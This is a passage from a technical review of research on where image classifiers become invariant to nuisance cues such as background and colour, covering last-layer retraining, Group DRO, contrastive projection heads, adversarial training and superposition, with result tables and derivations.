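Training only a new head worked about as well as Group DRO, which adjusts the whole network. Average accuracy fell by about four points on each dataset. This average weights the groups by their frequency in the training data, where the nuisance cue usually predicts the correct label, so a head that stops using the cue loses some of the accuracy it provided.

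The procedure worked even on a network whose training settings had left it with only 24.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Training a new head raised that to 88.0%.

These results show that robustness can come from the head. The procedure leaves the extractor's parameters unchanged. Before it, the classifier's answers depended heavily on the background, so the features must have encoded the background. They encode it just as much afterwards, but most of the errors in the worst group are gone.

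Worst-group accuracy measures invariance only indirectly, however. Kirichenko and colleagues tested it more directly on ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad categories. They kept one ImageNet extractor fixed and trained different heads on it. They then replaced the background of each test image with another scene, with a painting, and with plain black, white, red, green and blue. Changing the background changed 12.5% of the answers from a head trained on ordinary photographs, and 7.6% from a head trained on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. The second head was less sensitive to the background but far from invariant to it.

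### Coloured digits and stacked images

Colour was the nuisance cue in a further experiment, which used no pretrained network. The task was to sort handwritten digits into five classes (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on). Each class had its own colour in most of the training images, while the validation and test images had random colours. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from scratch and then gave it a fresh head. The worst-group accuracies were:

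| Training digits in their class's colour | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original head | 85.1% | 66.0% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fresh head | 93.8% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

A network trained on digits whose colours were unrelated to their class scored 94.5%, and the fresh head came close to that when colour matched the class 95% of the time. In the last two columns, the original head misclassified every image in the worst group, so colour was clearly affecting the features. A fresh head on the same features still classified more than three quarters of that group correctly by shape. It fell short of 94.5%, and a better choice of balanced training images may not close the gap, because training puts little pressure on the extractor to learn shape well when colour predicts the label perfectly.

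The results were much the same on Dominoes, a dataset in which each example is two stacked images. The top image, a handwritten 0 or 1, is the nuisance cue. The bottom image determines the label and is harder to recognise: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top image matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training examples, a newly trained head could classify the bottom image almost as well as a network trained without the nuisance cue.

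### What group-robust training changes

Deep feature reweighting shows that changing the head alone can make a classifier robust. Classifiers that become robust by other means may not rely on the head in this way. Group DRO, for example, updates every layer, so it could in principle improve the features, the head or both.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether group-robust training produces a better representation of the core feature or mainly a better head. They trained networks on four image datasets and two text datasets, using the standard method, Group DRO, and two simpler methods that sample rare classes or rare groups more often. They left out the methods that need group labels where the training data had none. They measured each network's worst-group accuracy twice, first with its own head and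 then with a fresh head trained on balanced validation data. The advantage of group-robust training should survive the change of head if it comes from a better representation, and disappear if it comes mainly from a better head.

It mostly disappeared:

| Training method | Waterbirds, own head | Waterbirds, fresh head | CelebA, own head | CelebA, fresh head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.9% | 91.1% | 44.0% | 89.4% |
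| Rare groups sampled more often, stopped early | 77.4% | 90.7% | 83.7% | 89.8% |
| Group DRO | 68.5% | 88.2% | 66.3% | 90.4% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.7% | 89.9% | 90.6% | 91.1% |

Group DRO with early stopping beat standard training by 22 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA when each model kept its original head. With newly trained heads, it was about one point behind on Waterbirds and about two ahead on CelebA. Across all the datasets, no group-robust method with a newly trained head gained more than one or two points over standard training.

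Early stopping seems to work through the head as well. A Group DRO network trained to the end on Waterbirds had 68.5% worst-group accuracy, and training a new head on the same features raised it to 88.2%. The core feature was still readable, but the original head had come to give too much weight to the background. The best Group DRO runs gained almost nothing from a new head, so their original heads must already have been close to the best available.

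Izmailov and colleagues found a similar result with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. On CelebA, networks trained without it did about five points worse than the best setting with their original heads, but did best when given new heads. The penalty apparently improved how the heads weighted the features rather than the features themselves.

They concluded that group-robust methods succeed mainly by improving the last layer. The evidence for this is strong for the core feature. But a nuisance cue such as the background doesn't help a fresh head trained on balanced data, so two extractors can get the same score with fresh heads even if they retain different amounts of information about the background.

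### The projection head in contrastive learning

Supporters of the head-level view can also point to networks that train without labels. SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, makes two randomly altered copies of each photograph by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. A ResNet-50 turns each copy into a list of features, h. A small extra network called the projection head turns h into a second list:

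z = W₂ ReLU(W₁ h)

Training pulls together the z of two copies of the same photograph and pushes apart those of different photographs. For copies i and j of one photograph, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

where sim measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, k runs over all the other copies in the batch, and τ is a constant. This loss explicitly rewards invariance to the alterations, which standard training does not, but it does so at z. When training is over, users throw the projection head away and keep h.

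Chen and colleagues suspected that the projection head was removing information that h still contained. They tested this by training small nonlinear networks on either h or z to identify which alteration an image had undergone. In this test, h and z each had 2,048 entries.

| What to predict | Guessing | From h, before the projection head | From z, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
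| Rotation (0°, 90°, 180° or 270°) | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or with added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or reduced to edges | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

The angle of rotation was fairly easy to predict before the projection head and practically impossible to predict after it. Most of the information about noise and edge filtering was also lost. But even though training had included strong colour distortion, a probe on the head's output, z, could still tell colour images from greyscale ones 97.4% of the time. The error rate rose almost fourfold, from 0.7% to 2.6%, but the cue was still there. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a head can discard what the layer below it keeps, but not that it discards colour. It also tested only whether an image had any colour, which is a much coarser property than hue.

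The extra information in h helps with classification. A linear classifier trained to recognise ImageNet classes from h was more than ten percentage points more accurate than one trained on z.

### Why the layer below keeps more

Later work explains how a loss that demands invariance at one layer can leave the layer before it less invariant. Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, began with a network of two linear layers, W₁ and W₂, the second of which acts as the projection head. They showed that, from a suitable starting point, training keeps the two layers in balance:

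W₁ W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀ W₂

As a result, a property of the input that has weight γ after the first layer has weight γ² after the second. If two properties have weights of 0.9 and 0.3 after the first layer, their weights after the second are 0.81 and 0.09, so the ratio between them grows from 3 to 9. Random alterations that scramble a property lower its weight, so a nuisance cue is much weaker after the projection head than before it. In this linear case, both layers still represent the same properties.

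With a nonlinear activation function, a property can vanish entirely from the projection head's output while the layer before the head still keeps it. Xue and colleagues analysed a simple network in which each output is zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. They considered a property that the alterations scramble completely, which makes it useless for matching two copies of an image. They proved that, for certain starting weights, the property's weight goes to zero after the projection head but stays above a fixed positive value before it. Because of the threshold, once the head's output for the property is zero, small changes to the earlier weight no longer affect the loss, so training stops reducing that weight. The result fails if weight decay keeps shrinking every parameter regardless of the loss, but the researchers note that weight decay is usually too weak in practice to have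 much effect of this kind.

Another test of the idea used photographs with handwritten digits pasted onto them. During training, the random alterations sometimes deleted the digit from one of the two copies of a photograph, which discouraged the network from representing digits. A classifier trained on the features before the projection head outperformed one trained on the features after it, and the gap grew as the deletions became more frequent.

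Xue and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to ordinary classifiers. They used labels to train a ResNet-18 with a projection head on 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. They then trained linear classifiers to distinguish the 100 narrower categories within them. Accuracy was 33.7% using features from before the projection head and 29.7% using features from after it. For the 20 broad categories, the accuracies were nearly equal, at 53.1% and 53.2%. The projection head had lost some of the differences within each broad category but kept the information needed to tell the broad categories apart.

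Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head Is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, give an account in terms of mutual information. Let R be the target of the contrastive training, in other words which copies belong together, and let Y be the label in some later task. Images pass through h and then z on the way to R. They prove that

I(Y; h) ≥ I(R; Y) − [ I(h; z) − I(h; R) ]

The bracketed term, which is never negative, is the information about h that passes through the projection head but is unrelated to the contrastive target. The smaller this term is, the more information h is guaranteed to hold about the later task. A good projection head should therefore pass on what the contrastive target requires and block the rest.

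Ouyang and colleagues then built projection heads that filter more strictly and tested them with ResNet-18 extractors. One version let only a small fraction of its hidden activations through. On CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on h from 58.1% to 62.0%. Two other versions, one that rounded each output to a few fixed values and one that added a penalty on I(h; z), gave smaller gains. With all three, accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter, presumably because the projection head started to block information that training needed. The theorem gives a lower limit on what h must contain, but it does not prove that ordinary training produces such a filter. The researchers also had to use a stand-in for mutual information, which nobody can measure precisely in networks of this size.

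This account resembles Achille and Soatto's argument about minimal features, except that the bottleneck sits above the features that people keep. Because of that difference, the contrastive results support the head-level view of classifiers only by analogy. A projection head has a hidden layer and a nonlinear activation function, and its training loss directly rewards invariance, whereas a classifier's head is a single linear layer. If we turned a SimCLR network into a classifier by putting a linear layer on top of z, the projection head would become part of the feature extractor, and the missing rotation information would be an example of extractor-level invariance just below the head.

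### Pretrained extractors and perfect correlations

One objection to the Waterbirds results is that the extractors had already learned about birds before being trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training extractors from scratch. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 6.9% with the original head and only 53.9% with a fresh one. On CelebA, which has more than thirty times as many training images, the figures were 39.8% and 85.0%. They also put a fresh head on an ImageNet extractor without training the extractor further, which gave 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA.

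Izmailov and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt Large, a newer network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species. With a new head, it reached 94.0% on Waterbirds without training its feature extractor on the dataset, and 94.3% after training it. They advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of how well a method learns features.

The objection is sound but affects only part of the argument. Success on Waterbirds is weak evidence about whether biased training teaches a network the core feature, because the network had mostly learned it in pretraining. A fresh head can still be robust on top of features that encode the background. The results on CelebA and the coloured digits show that this does not always require pretraining.

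Perfect correlations pose a harder problem. In the Dominoes experiment, when the top half matched the label in every training image, the networks got 0% accuracy in the worst group. To test whether they had learned anything about the bottom half, Kirichenko and colleagues compared them with networks trained only on the top half, giving both a new head trained on full images. The network originally trained on full images was better at telling 7s from 9s, with 99% accuracy against about 92%. It was no better at telling coats from dresses or cars from trucks, even though the comparison network scored just 61.4% on cars and trucks, not far above guessing. On these two tasks, the extractor had not learned the core feature in any useful way, so a new head had little to work with.

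This agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that a network may suppress one of two redundant properties, and it shows the limit of what reweighting can do. But removing the rare groups from training does not always have this effect. In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained the extractors without the rare groups and used balanced images only to train fresh heads. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. However, the Waterbirds extractors had the benefit of pretraining, and the CelebA test left out only blond men, so the training images still showed dark hair on both men and women.

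Retraining only a classifier's head does little to reduce its reliance on some cues, such as texture. Researchers measure this reliance with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. An ordinary ResNet-50 went by shape in 21.4% of the cases where it chose one or the other. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its head on ImageNet photographs whose textures had been replaced with those of paintings, which raised the figure to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%, so retraining the head alone gave only about a fifth of that improvement.

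### Whether the nuisance cue stays in the features

Most of these experiments measure how well a head can decode the core feature. The head-level view also requires that the nuisance cue remain in the features of a robust classifier. Success at decoding the core feature is not evidence of this, since an extractor could represent birds perfectly and retain no trace of the background.

There is direct evidence that the features keep the cue after standard training. Izmailov and colleagues trained fresh heads to predict the background from the features of Waterbirds networks. On a ResNet-50 trained without data augmentation, these heads reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy, about the same as fresh heads trained to predict the bird. Across a range of networks, training on Waterbirds did not consistently make the background easier or harder to predict. On CelebA, however, gender became harder to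 predict during training in many of the networks, which somewhat supports the view that feature extractors remove nuisance cues.

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studied why a network might keep a cue it no longer needs, mostly using artificial strings of +1s and −1s. In one set-up, the label was the product of ten of the digits. This product, the core feature, is harder to learn than the nuisance cue, which was the product of four other digits. The two agreed in 90% of the training examples. A network with one hidden layer learned the cue first and the core feature much later. After the network had learned the core feature, a newly trained head could still recover the cue from the hidden layer. The hidden units had split into two sets, one responding to the cue's digits and the other to the label's.

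A simplified version of their analysis shows why the cue keeps its influence. Suppose the core feature adds c to the lead of the correct answer, and the cue adds n when it agrees with the label and subtracts n when it disagrees. If they agree in a share q of the examples, the average loss is

−q log σ(c + n) − (1 − q) log σ(c − n)

where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). For q = 0.9 and c = 0, the loss is smallest at n = log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. As the network learns the core feature and c grows, the best n falls, but only towards half that value. Giving the cue some weight remains worthwhile as long as the network is less than completely certain. In balanced data, where q = 0.5, the best n is exactly 0 whatever the value of c. This is the situation that deep feature reweighting creates for the new head. Qiu and colleagues confirmed that retraining the head sharply lowered its weights on the units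 that respond to the cue, relative to its weights on the others.

When one new head was trained to predict the label and another to predict the cue on image datasets, few features had large weights in both. If a cue has its own features, a head can ignore it simply by giving those features little weight, without relying on opposing effects to cancel out.

In the same experiments, when the cue agreed with the label in only about 60% of the examples, it became harder to read from the hidden layer as the network learned the core feature. This complicates the head-level view. Group DRO gives extra weight to rare groups, which weakens the correlation the network effectively trains on. It may therefore make the cue fade somewhat from the hidden layer, even though standard training on the same images would not.

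Deng and colleagues point out that high worst-group accuracy does not show whether the features have lost the cue or the head ignores it. On CelebA, their Group DRO classifier lost its robustness when its head was replaced with a new one trained on biased data, which suggests that the features of at least one such classifier still contained the cue.

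## What adversarial training keeps and discards

Adversarial training changes every layer of a network, and researchers disagree about how it affects the features. Some hold that the features still describe the image richly and that the head uses only part of that description. Others hold that the training removes whatever an attacker could exploit, so the features contain less information than those of an ordinary network. The first view would fit invariance to colour that arises in the head, and the second would fit invariance that arises in the feature extractor, provided that colour is part of the information removed.

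### Rebuilding an image from its features

The best-known evidence for rich features comes from a technique called representation inversion. Engstrom and colleagues took the features of a target image x₂, started from an unrelated image x₁, and adjusted the pixels of x₁ until its features matched those of the target:

min over δ of ‖φ(x₁ + δ) − φ(x₂)‖

The bars denote Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the vector's squared entries. Gradient descent changes the pixels while the network's parameters stay fixed. The objective has no term that favours natural-looking images, so any resemblance to the target must come from the features.

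With an ordinary ResNet-50, the procedure produces an image that still looks like x₁ but has nearly the same features as x₂. Engstrom and colleagues repeated it with ResNet-50s they had adversarially trained against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 3. With these networks, the result looked like x₂, whether the search began from another photograph or from random noise. The procedure also worked for photographs from classes absent from training and for artificial patterns. To get close to x₂'s features in a robust network, the search had to be allowed to move much farther than 3 from x₁, whereas a small change to the image was enough in an ordinary network.

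Inversion could in principle show whether the features retain colour. If φ were invariant to recolouring, a photograph and all its recoloured copies would match the target's features equally well, so the result would tend to keep the colours of the starting image. Correct colours from many different starting points would therefore show that the features carry colour. But Engstrom and colleagues judged the results by eye, for general resemblance, and did not compare their colours with those of the targets. Their one specific observation about colour is that what they call "red limbs" appeared in photographs they had altered to raise the value of a single feature.

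In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained a generator network to turn a classifier's activations back into images, and measured the pixel accuracy of the reconstructions in decibels. Reconstructions from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet averaged 19.9 decibels for a robust network and 17.6 for an ordinary one. For VGG-16, the averages were 21.1 and 18.4, a difference equivalent to cutting the squared error by almost half.

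These numbers are limited evidence about colour. The measure doesn't separate errors in colour from errors in brightness, and a generator trained on many photographs can supply likely colours by itself, such as green for grass. In AlexNet and VGG-16, several more layers also lie between the activations used for reconstruction and the head. Still, the ordinary networks' activations supported reconstructions that were only moderately worse, so the failure of direct inversion in these networks is weak evidence that they have lost the content of the image. The failure mostly reflects how easily tiny perturbations move their features.

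Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for images that roughly preserve the score for a class while changing the activations of an inner layer as much as possible. In a robust ResNet-50, doing this at a middle layer mainly changed texture and colour, while doing it at a deep layer tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects. The middle layers thus seem to respond strongly to colour changes that matter little to the class score. However, the descriptions of the image changes are qualitative, and the scores fell by 34% on average in the version of the search that maximised the change in the pixels. The experiment also doesn't show whether the later layers of the extractor or the head remove the effect of the colour change.

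### Retraining the head of a robust network

Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, tested more directly whether robust features hold information that the head does not use. They froze the extractor of an adversarially trained network, discarded its head and trained a fresh one for 15 epochs on ordinary, unattacked images from the same dataset. They did this for ResNet-18s trained against perturbations of different Euclidean lengths, and attacked each classifier with perturbations of the length used in its training. Each cell gives the accuracy with the original head and then with the fresh one, in per cent:

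| Length of perturbation | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary images | 88.3 → 88.8 | 80.1 → 82.5 | 64.4 → 72.2 | 59.3 → 67.7 | 46.5 → 56.5 |
| CIFAR-10, under attack | 68.3 → 67.2 | 51.4 → 46.8 | 33.4 → 20.4 | 22.9 → 8.7 | 16.3 → 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary images | 63.7 → 64.2 | 58.0 → 57.6 | 49.7 → 52.3 | 37.4 → 46.0 | 27.4 → 39.6 |
| CIFAR-100, under attack | 36.1 → 36.7 | 22.5 → 21.4 | 13.1 → 8.2 | 9.5 → 4.1 | 6.4 → 1.7 |

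On CIFAR-10, the fresh head was more accurate on ordinary images at every length, but it lost more accuracy under attack than it gained on ordinary images. At length 2, for example, it gained 7.8 points and lost 13.0. The pattern was the same but weaker on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 trained at length 5 gained 2.6 points and lost 5.7. CIFAR-100 was a partial exception, because the gain in points was larger than the loss at lengths 3 and 4. However, accuracy under attack was already low at those lengths, and at length 4 the fresh head lost almost three quarters of it.

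The gains mean that the features contained class information that the original head did not use. The losses help show where the invariance lies. If the attacks had barely moved the features, almost any head would have withstood them. But at length 2 on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against the fresh head and not the original on at least 13 of every 100 test images. The features must have moved on those images, and the original head must have given the movement little weight. Part of this network's robustness to adversarial perturbations was therefore in its head. The extractor also contributed, since an ordinary network's accuracy under attack is usually far below 20.4%.

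*Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) had reached a different conclusion from nearly the same experiment. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues took networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, reset the deepest blocks and retrained them on ordinary images. When they retrained only the head and the normalisation step before it, accuracy under attack rose slightly above the original 45.8% on CIFAR-10 and 22.8% on CIFAR-100. When they retrained more blocks, accuracy under attack suddenly dropped. They inferred that robustness comes mainly from the deep features.

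The two experiments differ in many settings. Shafahi and colleagues used a much wider network, and their attacks could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, with no separate limit on Euclidean length. The most likely reason for the disagreement is how much accuracy each network had lost in becoming robust. Shafahi and colleagues' network scored 87.3% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Carletti and colleagues' closest match, the network trained against attacks of length 0.5, scored 88.3% and lost only 1.1 points of robustness. On CIFAR-100, Shafahi and colleagues' network scored 59.9%, which falls between the scores of Carletti and colleagues' networks trained at lengths 0.5 and 1. Robustness rose by 0.6 points and fell by 1.1 points in those two networks, respectively. The large losses of robustness occurred only in networks trained against stronger attacks, which had lost much more accuracy.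 In those networks, a fresh head can gain more accuracy by using information that an attacker can easily disturb.

Width looks like a poor explanation, because on ImageNet at length 3, Carletti and colleagues found similar losses for ResNet-18 (3.9 points), ResNet-50 (4.4) and a ResNet-50 with wider layers (4.0). How each team trained its heads may have contributed, but neither team varied the settings one at a time.

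Some algebra helps to reconcile the results:

‖W[φ(x + δ) − φ(x)]‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the head can amplify a change in the features. Stable features from the extractor make any head with moderate weights robust, but large weights on the feature directions that still change can undo this.

Robustness also carries over only partly when the new head is trained for a different task. Shafahi and colleagues adversarially trained a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, then trained a head on it for CIFAR-10. The resulting network had 17.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 45.8% for a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 itself and 0% for the same transfer from an ordinary extractor. *CARTL* (2021) reports that retraining only the head for a new dataset gives low accuracy, which limits robustness, and that retraining a few more layers raises both.

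### Less information about the input

Achille and Soatto's argument about minimal features implies that a good classifier should discard information the label doesn't require, yet one can reconstruct much of an image from robust features. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Achille and colleagues, 2020) tries to resolve this conflict by distinguishing the information the features contain from the information the classifier effectively uses.

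They begin with sensitivity. Suppose the features z have some randomness, so that each image gives a distribution of possible features. A matrix S describes how fast this distribution changes as the image changes in each direction. The worst perturbation of length ε changes the distribution by about

(ε²/2) · λ₁

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of S, the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Training that limits the effect of the worst perturbation must therefore keep λ₁ small. Training on random noise of the same length limits only the average sensitivity over all directions, which can leave a few directions very sensitive.

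A trained network is deterministic, and if its features determine the image exactly, their mutual information with the image is infinite. So Terzi and colleagues add noise to the network's parameters, imitating the randomness of training with small batches, and count only the information about the image that survives, which they call the effective information. In their formula, it falls as the determinant of the average sensitivity matrix falls. The determinant is the product of all the eigenvalues, so a small λ₁, the largest of them, limits its size, although the others could in principle rise within that limit.

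The paper's experimental support is narrower than its theory. In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, the parameters held less information about the training set as ε rose. For the features, the paper offers the derivation and a set of "effective images", which are made by inverting features computed with the noisy parameters and lose detail as ε rises. In discussing these images, the paper says that green is so closely associated with the class "frog" in CIFAR-10 that a robust network can come to rely on it. Adversarial training apparently does not remove colour of that kind.

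Terzi and colleagues also trained new linear classifiers on frozen feature extractors. Robust extractors did better than ordinary ones on tasks sufficiently different from the original, and the advantage grew with the difference. They argue that the network need not destroy irrelevant information and can instead leave it where the original classifier cannot use it. A new classifier head can evidently use some of it. This is close to the view that invariance arises in the head, despite the paper's title.

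### Superposition and the toy model

A more literal claim that adversarial training discards things comes from research on superposition, the storage of more properties in a layer than it has activations. A layer with n activations can give n properties their own directions, all at right angles, so that the strength of each can be read without disturbance from the rest. With more than n properties, some directions must overlap. A property with strength a and direction f then adds

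a (f · g)

to the reading of another property with direction g. This false contribution is called interference. If only a few properties are present in any one image, interference usually stays small, and the network gains capacity cheaply. An attacker can spoil the arrangement by raising many overlapping properties a little at once, so that their small contributions add up. (Papers on superposition call these properties "features", which elsewhere means the entries of φ(x).)

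*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed in a very small network that vulnerability to attack rises with the number of properties per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a similar network to test whether adversarial training reduces superposition in turn. Its input x is a list of 100 numbers, one for each property, most of them zero when the data are sparse. The network squeezes the list into 20 activations and rebuilds it:

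h = W x, then x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The network's loss is the squared difference between x̂ and x. After adversarial training, the network represented fewer properties at the same level of sparsity. Gorton and Lewis compared two models closely and found that average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

Nobody knows the full list of properties that a real image classifier represents, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition in ResNet-18 indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a layer's activations by combining a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. For a given number of entries, the error was smaller in more robust versions of ResNet-18. They took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other reason for the lower error. Carletti and colleagues found that robust networks have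 many more channels that nearly duplicate one another. This may also explain the lower error, because repetitive activations are easier to reconstruct whether or not superposition has fallen.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tested which properties a network drops under adversarial training, using the same toy model and data, where it was known in advance which properties were robust. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 of the 100 properties by 6.0 and treated these as robust, and multiplied the values of the other 70 by 0.2 and treated those as non-robust. A property counted as dropped if its column of W had shrunk to almost nothing. At all four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust properties. A model with standard training dropped none at the two highest levels.

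This result is very clean, largely because of the relative sizes of the attacks and the properties. The attacks were a tenth of the average length of the inputs, or roughly 1. A non-robust property never exceeds 0.2, so a single attack can overwhelm it, while an active robust property usually has a value above 5.

The larger limitation is that the model rebuilds its input and has no labels. In classification, non-robustness is about the label. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, set out the usual definition for two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. A property p is useful if the average of y · p(x) is positive, and robust if the average of

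min over δ of y · p(x + δ)

is positive too. A non-robust property is useful but not robust. Elimadi acknowledges that size is only a stand-in for this. A nuisance cue such as the tint of a photograph can be large, hard to attack and useless for the label all at once. The toy model contains nothing like that, because it has to rebuild every property, so it cannot show whether a classifier would keep such a cue.

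### Smoother filters and more colour detectors

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The adversarial training used perturbations of Euclidean length up to 3.

Adversarial training changed the filters, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides across its input. The researchers measured roughness by how much neighbouring weights differ, so a filter for fine, rapidly alternating patterns scores high. Average roughness fell from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet. In ResNet-50 it rose slightly, from 18.4 to 20.0, although its first-layer filters were also smoother.

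Smooth filters average over neighbouring pixels, which cancels noise that differs from pixel to pixel. To check this, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen added random noise to photographs and measured how much rougher the activations became. The activations hardly changed in the first layer of the robust AlexNet, while the noise passed through the first layer of the ordinary one. The robust network was also more stable in higher layers, but the extractor's early layers had already removed most of the noise.

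Adversarial training also changed what individual channels respond to. The researchers measured this with Network Dissection, which compares where a channel is active with regions of photographs that people have marked as showing, for example, a dog, a striped surface or something red. The method labels each channel with whichever of about 1,400 concepts it overlaps best. About 11% of the channels tested in AlexNet, 15% in GoogLeNet and 10% in ResNet-50 shifted towards textures and colours, mostly away from objects and parts of objects. The number of colour detectors rose by 117% in AlexNet and 102% in GoogLeNet. The increases in texture and colour detectors were often larger in higher layers.

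This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a robust extractor filters out colour before it reaches the head. If it did, a robust network should have fewer colour detectors in its higher layers than an ordinary network does. In ResNet-50, averaging each channel of the last stage they examined over image positions gives φ(x).

Each channel gets only the label that fits it best, so a channel's label can change from "dog" to "brown" because it has become worse at picking out dogs, even if it responds to brown exactly as before. A label also doesn't describe everything a channel contributes. When Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen switched off channels one at a time, those labelled as texture detectors in the robust AlexNet mattered about equally for recognising shapes and textures. The safe reading is that many channels in the high layers of robust networks respond to colour, and that adversarial training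 did not remove them.

### Fine patterns and broad areas of colour

The evidence that robust features are rich and the evidence that they have lost something mostly concern different parts of the image. A perturbation of limited length can erase only faint patterns. Suppose a detector computes u · x, where u is a weight vector of length 1. A perturbation of length ε can change the output by at most ε, whatever pattern the detector detects, so it can cancel the output only if the output's original magnitude was at most ε.

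The red channel of a photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 50,176 values, here scaled from 0 to 1. A detector for overall redness gives each value a weight of 1/224, so making the whole picture redder by 0.1 raises its output by 0.1 × 224 = 22.4. A detector for a fine checkerboard has weights that alternate between +1/224 and −1/224, and a faint checkerboard that alternately adds and subtracts 0.005 raises its output by 1.12. A perturbation of length 3 can change either output by at most 3, so it can erase or even reverse the checkerboard but cancel less than a seventh of the added redness.

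A network can become robust by discarding fine, faint patterns while keeping broad areas of colour. The first-layer filters that Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen displayed are consistent with this. Many of the edge detectors in the ordinary AlexNet were colourful, while those in the robust one were often black and white. Colour at sharp edges seems to have become less important, but more channels responded to coloured regions. An image rebuilt from such features could have roughly the right colours but lack fine detail.

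But fine patterns are sometimes parts of broader ones. Springer and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images altered so that only non-robust properties predicted the label. They then tested it on images rebuilt by inversion from a robust network's features, in which only robust properties should predict the label. It scored 23.4% on one such set, where guessing gives 10%. In a stricter version, where the broad content of the training images pointed to the wrong label, the score was still 14.3%. They conclude that some non-robust properties respond to small parts of larger patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. Colour could behave the same way, with a robust network losing the fine speckling of a bird's plumage but keeping its overall brown.

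The difference in scale does not resolve every conflict. In Elimadi's toy model, adversarial training removed all non-robust properties from the features, which would leave none for a new head to use. Carletti and colleagues' new heads evidently did use some, especially after adversarial training against strong attacks. Real robust extractors therefore keep some non-robust information, and the original head gives it little weight.

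Small perturbations can barely change broad colour, so when that colour is irrelevant to the label, the adversarial objective adds no particular pressure to remove it. The objective adds pressure to keep colour only when it helps with the label, as green does for frogs. Whether a network keeps irrelevant colour should therefore depend mostly on the pressures already present in standard training. After standard training, Hermann and Lampinen could still decode an irrelevant colour from the upper layers using probes.

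## Whether adversarially trained classifiers are invariant to colour at all

Asking where a classifier becomes invariant to colour assumes that its answers stay the same when colours change. Most of the tests are evidence against this assumption for adversarially trained classifiers. When the colours of an image change, these classifiers usually lose at least as large a share of their accuracy as ordinary classifiers do, and sometimes a larger share.

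### How far a hue rotation moves an image

Turning pure red into pure green far exceeds the usual limits in adversarial training, but most photographs have duller colours, so a fairer example is a tan pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Its distance r from the grey diagonal is about 0.14. Turning its hue by an angle θ moves it by

2 r sin(θ/2)

For a turn of 36 degrees, that is about 0.087. If every pixel in a 224 × 224 photograph is about this colourful, the whole change has a Euclidean length of 224 × 0.087, or nearly 20. A typical limit in adversarial training on ImageNet is 3, which would cover a turn of about 5 degrees. The other common kind of limit, 8/255 (about 0.03) for each colour value, would cover about 16 degrees for this tan, since the 36-degree turn changes the green value by 0.068. More vivid colours exceed either limit at smaller turns.

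A hue rotation also shifts all the tan pixels in the same direction, so the shifts add up in a detector that averages over an area, whereas random noise of the same magnitude would mostly cancel out.

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) point out in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* that distance in red, green and blue values is a poor guide to how different two colours look. This distance also mixes brightness with hue. So for an attack that recolours images, they also used a colour space in which distance roughly matches perceived difference.

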